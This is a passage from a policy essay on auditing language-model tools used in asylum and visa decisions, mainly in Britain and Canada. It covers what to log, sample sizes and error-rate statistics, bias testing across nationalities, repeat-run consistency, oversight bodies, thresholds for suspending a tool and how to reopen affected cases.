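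The tribunal has since changed its judicial review claim form to require a lawyer to sign a statement of truth that each authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point. A lawyer who signs this falsely should expect a referral to their regulator. A supervisor who lets a junior colleague's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than someone who misses their own. The tribunal also warned that uploading clients' letters to a public chatbot breaches confidentiality.

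The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada decides refugee claims and some immigration appeals. Its *Practice notice*, in force since 7 September 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to create or materially change text in a document for the board to declare it and name the person who verified the content. The notice also requires disclosure of any AI transcription or translation. It bans using AI to draft or rewrite a person's own account, because the account has to reflect that person's knowledge and experience.

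The notice applies to every party, so it should also cover government lawyers who appear before the board. But it covers only what parties submit, so it doesn't apply to what an officer read before making a decision. A refugee claimant in Canada can't have a language model rewrite her story for the board. In Britain, the Home Office uses a language model to rewrite claimants' interviews for officers without telling the claimants.

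There are reasons for treating the two sides differently. A claimant's written account is evidence, while the British summary formally isn't. In English judicial review, departments also have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain honestly how they reached a decision. But that duty applies only once someone brings a challenge, and the claimant may not know there is anything to challenge.

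A department could adopt the lawyers' rules with little extra work. The officer would sign a statement for every source in a refusal, confirming that the source exists, that the applicant can find it and that it supports the claim. No officer could honestly have signed that statement in the Moroccan case.

Signatures alone won't be enough. The Upper Tribunal saw considerably more fictitious citations in the second half of 2025, even after the High Court had warned lawyers about them in a widely reported judgment. The tribunal can refer lawyers to a regulator, but immigration officers generally don't have one. The closest equivalent would be to order the department to pay the applicant's costs whenever an officer has confirmed a source that doesn't exist.

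## Auditing the tool in use

A costs order works only if an applicant notices the false source and brings a challenge. An audit can also find mistakes in cases that nobody challenged, but only if the department has kept a record of what the officer saw.

### What to log for each case

| Log entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether errors began after an update |
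| Full instruction, including any part hidden from the officer | Whether the department told the model to look for contradictions, for example |
| Documents the model received | Whether the model missed a fact or never had it |
| Output exactly as the officer saw it | What may have misled the officer |
| Officer's edits and final text | Which errors the officer caught |
| When the officer opened each document, and for how long | Whether the officer had time to read the transcript |
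| Nationality, language, interpreter and office | Whether errors are more common in some groups |
| Result and any later reversal | Whether errors may have changed decisions |

Every case needs its own record of the instruction given to the model, because a department can change it while keeping the same model. Open Rights Group points out that nothing guarantees the Home Office's instructions stay the same from case to case. Suppliers also retire old models, so an auditor may not be able to rerun the version the officer used.

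Officers' memories are a poor substitute for a log, because the officer who read the summary may have left by the time a tribunal hears an appeal. John Tuckett, the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that British asylum decision-makers were leaving at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job.

Logs from the official tools also don't record the use of unofficial ones. Tuckett found evidence that officers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. In the inspectorate's 2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS in interviews or decisions. Respondents may not be typical, but an auditor who finds an invented source should check network records for public chatbot use as well as the official logs.

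Managers shouldn't use the timing records to judge individual officers. If they do, officers will learn to leave a transcript open while they do something else.

#### How long to keep the logs

A retention period that ends at the deadline for challenging a decision is too short, because a court may not ask for the record until months after the applicant has filed. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties start, Article 26(6) will require authorities to keep a tool's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for an appeal that takes a year. Canadian privacy regulations generally require departments to keep personal information used in a decision about someone for at least two years after its last use. A summary that an officer read before refusing an application arguably falls under that rule.

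Privacy law in Britain and the EU also sets an upper limit, because a department can't keep identifiable data for longer than it needs. An asylum log may contain an account of rape or the names of relatives still in danger. A reasonable rule would be to keep the full log until two years after the last chance to challenge the decision. The department could then delete the text and keep only the model version, the error scores and broad categories such as language. Removing the claimant's name from the text wouldn't be enough, because her story can still identify her.

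### How many cases to check

Home Office specialists failed 45 of the 203 live ACS summaries they checked, or 22%. If the sample was random, the usual 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 17% to 28%. The margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of checks, so halving it would take four times as many checks, or about 800.

The Home Office hasn't published how it chose the 203 summaries. The true error rate could be much lower if specialists looked mainly at summaries that officers had complained about, or higher if they chose short, simple interviews. Checking more summaries chosen in the same way wouldn't help. Software should therefore pick the cases at random before anyone has seen the output. Auditors can also look at suspicious cases, but they should report those results separately.

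Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is uncertain because the department hasn't published the total number of summaries. Illingworth estimated the total at about 70,000 by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. This estimate looks high, since Tuckett reports that only about 58,500 cases were waiting for an initial decision in October 2025.

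The number of summaries checked matters more than the percentage. A random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But 203 checks are too few to rule out rare errors or compare groups of claimants.

| Question | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Roughly how many summaries fail? | About 200, for a margin of six percentage points at a 22% failure rate |
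| Is a serious error rarer than 1%? | 300 with no such error, or about 475 with one |
| Does the tool fail for 5% of one nationality and 10% of another? | About 430 from each |

The audit uses 300 checks because a tool with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of making no errors in that many. Even a good tool can fail this test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors.

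The figure of 430 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a nationality makes up 5% of claims, a random sample of 203 would include about ten of its cases, and the auditor would need a random sample of 8,600 to include 430. Drawing a separate sample from each nationality and then weighting the results to get an overall rate takes much less work.

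Even 430 cases may not be enough if they aren't independent. Suppose 43 interpreters handled ten cases each, and errors in cases with the same interpreter have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then contains only as much information as about 226 independent cases (430 divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1). An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the auditor should confirm any difference in a new sample.

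### Testing for unequal treatment

#### Paired applications

An auditor can run a few hundred real files through the tool twice, changing only the nationality the second time, to find effects too small to show up in a single case.

Suppose the auditor runs 500 study permit files through a triage tool, once with a Ghanaian applicant and once with a French one. The tool gives both versions the same result in 470 files. Of the other 30, it flags only the Ghanaian version in 22 and only the French version in eight. If nationality made no difference, those 30 should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 60. This calculation, called McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different results.

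The tool in this example flags Ghanaians 2.8 percentage points more often. If it flags about a fifth of applications overall, a comparison of separate cases would need more than 3,000 from each nationality to reliably detect a gap that small. Pairing needs fewer cases because each file serves as its own comparison.

An auditor checking a summary tool should compare the summaries' wording as well as the facts they include, since "she failed to explain" and "she wasn't asked" could describe the same gap in an interview.

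#### Languages and interpreters

Paired applications contain the same documents, so they can't show whether a tool handles some groups' documents worse than others'. The auditor also needs error rates from real cases, broken down by language and interpreter.

The language a model works in can affect its judgment as well as its accuracy. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) compared models' ratings of the same universities and cities across languages and found evidence of nationality bias. Rating a city is very different from assessing an applicant, but the result is a good reason to repeat the paired test in every language the tool receives.

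Comparing a summary with an English transcript won't reveal an interpreter's mistakes. If the interpreter turned "cousin" into "brother", a summary that mentions a brother would pass. An independent linguist should therefore listen to the recordings for part of the sample.

Some comparisons need data that departments don't have. In 2023, the British inspectorate recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on claimants' vulnerabilities and on characteristics that equality law protects, such as disability and religion. Tuckett found that the recommendation was still open and that its deadline had been extended to March 2026. Until the department collects this data, it can't know whether its tools fail disabled claimants more often than others.

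#### Results on appeal

If tribunals overturn far more refusals for one nationality than for another, officers or their tools may be misjudging that nationality's claims. But claimants with good lawyers are more likely to appeal and win, and a tribunal may allow an appeal because of new evidence or because conditions in a country have changed. An auditor should read the successful appeals to see whether the tool contributed to the refusals.

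Tribunal statistics also miss refusals that the department withdraws before a hearing. According to Tuckett, 74% of the refusals that the Home Office's pre-appeal review unit withdrew in 2024 were withdrawn because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. The unit reviews a limited number of appeals, so this isn't the error rate for all refusals, but the withdrawn cases are a good place to look for errors caused by tools. Tuckett also found that the Home Office had been unable to send appeal results back to its decision-making units since it changed its casework system, so officers could lose the same argument repeatedly without finding out.

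### Running the same file again

A language model can summarise the same interview differently each time. Two claimants with identical accounts might therefore be treated differently if one summary includes a police report and the other leaves it out.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores fall when a model has to be right every time. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated run and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%.

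These figures don't translate directly into error rates for summaries. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so the results are more relevant to scanned passports and bank statements than to typed transcripts.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences between products that look similar after a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), two models' first-run scores on 25 engineering problems had overlapping margins of error. But GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

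The British tools probably run on an older model, GPT-4o. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), GPT-4o gave the same answer three times for only about a third of the items in two experiments, although the researchers used the setting meant to minimise randomness. The model had to choose between two answers about made-up words, which gave it less to go on than an interview would. But the result shows that a department can't assume this setting makes a tool consistent.

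Rare omissions take many runs to find. If a tool leaves out a claimant's police report in one run out of ten, an auditor needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. The auditor could choose 50 varied interviews, have a specialist list the important facts in each, and run the tool on each interview 30 times. Software could then search the 1,500 summaries for those facts, and a person could check the apparent omissions.

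Repeated runs can't replace checks against the transcript, because a tool that leaves out the police report every time is consistent but inaccurate.

### Errors that nobody reports

People who get a visa by mistake have no reason to appeal, so a department that learns about its tools only from appeals will hear about summaries that left out favourable facts and almost never about those that left out unfavourable ones. If it corrects only the reported errors, it may make the tool too generous. The tool can also become too strict if the department reacts mainly to crimes committed by people it admitted.

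Asylum grants based on too little evidence can be common. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team reviewed 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 of them didn't contain enough evidence for a decision, according to Tuckett. If the 47 were a random sample, the share of all 348 with too little evidence was probably between 65% and 88%. Some of those claimants may still have been refugees, because an officer can reach the right result without collecting enough evidence. The review doesn't show that AI caused the problem.

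By contrast, in its routine checks, the department rated only 6% of all asylum decisions as probably wrong in the year to October 2025. The two exercises used different samples and standards, but the gap shows how much an error rate can depend on what reviewers look for.

Some decisions to grant asylum leave auditors little to check. Of the 102 asylum cases inspectors examined, 11 had gone through a faster process, and many of these had no note explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that the reasons were recorded elsewhere in its system and that it now writes a separate note for every grant.

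Withdrawn applications are even easier to overlook. Suppose an intake tool wrongly flags the engineer's letter from her employer as missing, and she withdraws because she can't get another in time for the wedding. No officer has refused her, so her case won't appear in the refusal rate or reach a court. Auditors should therefore sample cases with every kind of outcome, including grants, withdrawals and forms returned as incomplete.

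### Who audits the tools

#### Departments

A department has the best access to its own files, but it has an interest in the result and its figures may be unreliable. Inspectors calculated that 54% of British asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and Tuckett couldn't reconcile the two. The department had also cut its target for routine checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%.

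In Canada, a committee of senior IRCC executives oversees new decision support tools, according to IRCC. The department's published impact assessments show outsiders what risks it expected, and a peer review adds an expert's view of the design. But documents written before launch can't show how often the tool fails afterwards. IRCC should add error rates from live use and update the documents after every significant change to the tool.

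#### Registers and inventories

Britain requires government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools (*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). They can leave out exempt information, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, which also covers when to update a record. The Home Office has one published record, about visitor visas.

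US agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. These can list a tool late, as with ICE's machine translation, or omit its error rates, as with USCIS's tool for finding copied asylum claims. Registers and inventories are useful mainly because outsiders can't ask about a tool they have never heard of. Each entry is still the agency's own description, so someone independent has to check it against the files.

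#### Inspectors and regulators

Britain's Chief Inspector can examine case files and interview staff, but can only make recommendations. In its reply to Neal's report on visit visas, the Home Office (2023) said it had already implemented four of the five recommendations. But when Tuckett's team inspected the department in 2025, it still hadn't followed a 2021 recommendation to publish a service standard for asylum decisions.

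Inspections are also slow. Tuckett's team interviewed staff in October 2025, and the report came out in June 2026. By then, a summary tool that only six of the surveyed decision-makers had used was available to every asylum caseworker. Inspections can test whether a department's own audits work, but they can't replace monthly checks.

Other bodies already review British asylum files. *Regular procedure*, a guide to the asylum process, cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions had significant or more serious errors in the year to May 2025. It also describes an audit of asylum interviews by the UN refugee agency, published in March 2026. Neither the figure nor the audit isolates the effect of AI, but reviewers who already have the file could compare the summary with the transcript with little extra work.

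The EU's AI Act assigns supervision of high-risk migration tools to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, but most of the duties they will enforce don't start until December 2027. Johari (2026) argues that the delay doesn't suspend the procedural duties that asylum authorities already have because of non-refoulement, the ban on returning people to persecution. Data protection authorities can also already investigate a tool under the GDPR.

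#### Outside monitors

Campaigners and lawyers are independent of the department but usually can't see its files. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian officers began using Chinook in 2018, but that most immigration lawyers first heard of it from a government affidavit in July 2021. Three of those lawyers, Will Tao, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed and Karina Juma, later helped found AIMICI, a non-profit that monitors such tools. AIMICI has written reports for courts and the Treasury Board Secretariat, and IRCC told the founders that their comments were crucial to its AI strategy.

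Juma told Mach that the strategy still doesn't explain how much the tools influence officers. AIMICI can't measure this influence from refusal letters. It would need IRCC to run a trial or give a trusted researcher access to logs and finished cases.

The most practical arrangement is for the department to run routine checks and an independent body to repeat some of them. An inspector could choose 100 of the 203 British summaries at random, have other specialists mark them without seeing the first scores, and publish how often the two sets of scores disagreed.

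### The gaps found in Britain in 2026

Britain has the most detailed public record of how a government monitors language models in asylum cases, mostly because MPs and campaigners kept asking about them.

The Home Office launched the summary tool before it had finished planning how to monitor it. On 28 April, the day after the launch, Norris told Parliament that the approach to evaluation and feedback "is being set out". Asked about independent audits earlier that month, Norris had listed staff training, a feedback inbox, logs of questions and internal testing, but no independent audit. Illingworth quotes the department's later explanation that the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration".

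That is a weak reason to put off an audit. Every asylum caseworker can now use both tools, and faults are easier to fix before thousands of cases depend on them. Norris said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods for the Home Office's pilots, but that isn't an audit of the tools in everyday use.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, found that the department had published no data protection assessment, equality assessment or standard operating procedure for either tool. They argue that the department can't show it has met its equality duty without an equality assessment. It does have equality assessments, and Mike Tapp, a junior minister, said in April that officials were updating them after the pilots and intended to publish them "in due course". He said the department hadn't decided whether to publish the data protection assessments.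 It has since released them, but only in redacted form.

According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office also confirmed that it hadn't followed the AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. That might excuse the early pilots, which took place before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but it doesn't explain the decisions to give the tools to all caseworkers in July 2025 and April 2026.

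The Home Office also fell behind in publishing its general figures on decision quality. In February 2026, Norris said officials had delayed the 2024/25 figures while they reviewed the method and thresholds. The department has since resumed publication with a more detailed scale, thoughtsonimmigration reports. This change makes it harder to compare decisions made before and after the tools arrived, so the department should also score some older cases by the new method.

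An independent inspection may follow, but nobody has promised one. ICIBI's plan for 2026–27 lists 12 new inspections, none of them specifically about AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's topics. The inspectorate has also started to inspect the pre-appeal review process, according to ICIBI's *Current inspections*. Inspectors could use that work to check whether a faulty summary contributed to any of the refusals that the Home Office withdrew.

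### When to suspend a tool and reopen decisions

A department should set its limits before launch, when it has no bad results to explain away. For example, it could decide that no more than 5% of summaries may contain a serious error, and have specialists check 200 random summaries each month.

| Serious errors in 200 | What the department should do |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Continue, because the true rate is probably below 5% |
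| 5 to 16 | Have a specialist approve every summary before an officer sees it, and check a larger sample |
| 17 or more | Suspend the tool, because the true rate is probably above 5% |

The middle row is important because a small sample often misses a bad tool. If the department acted only when it found 17 errors, a tool with a true error rate of 8% would pass the monthly check more than half the time.

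Some problems justify suspension without waiting for the monthly figures:

- The tool invented a fact or source that appeared in a refusal.
- The model or its instructions changed, and nobody repeated the tests.
- The department can't produce the output that an officer saw in a sampled case.
- A new sample confirms that the tool fails one group significantly more often than another.
- Officers catch too few of the errors that auditors plant.

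The suspension can be limited to the affected function or language. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should decide whether to suspend it. Officers need enough practice without the tool to keep working when it is off.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both British tools. A 22% failure rate would far exceed the limit in this example, but some of those 45 summaries may have failed because they weren't useful, rather than because they misstated facts. At a minimum, the department should have specialists approve every summary, as they did in the pilot, until it publishes how many have serious errors, including omissions. It should also restart testing of the policy search tool before officers rely on it again.

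#### Finding the other affected cases

Stopping a tool doesn't help people it has already harmed. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a useful model from university teaching, in which an AI system examined 247 students on their own computer code and students could appeal to teaching assistants. Of the 23 appeals, 13 came from one recurring error, which the university corrected for every affected student.

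An immigration department should treat a successful challenge as a reason to look for other cases with the same error. After the Moroccan case, the Home Office could search all its refusals for mentions of the policy note that nobody could find. If an error came from a particular model version or instruction, the department would be able to use its logs to find every case that used it.

The number of cases to reopen depends partly on what is at stake. Suppose 10,000 refusals relied on a faulty version of a tool. Even if a reviewer checked a random 300 and found none that should change, up to 1% of the total, or 100 people, might still have been wrongly refused. For visitor visas, the department could write to everyone affected and offer free reconsideration. For asylum, it should review all 10,000. At the pilot's 72 minutes per transcript, that would take about 12,000 hours, or a year's work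 for seven or eight officers.

The department should start with people facing removal and pause their removal until it has checked their cases. It should also contact people who withdrew because of something the tool got wrong, and applicants whose deadlines have passed, since they couldn't have challenged an error they didn't know about. If the review finds wrongful grants, the department should normally leave them in place unless the applicant lied. The people who received them may have moved their families or given up homes abroad because of a mistake that wasn't theirs.
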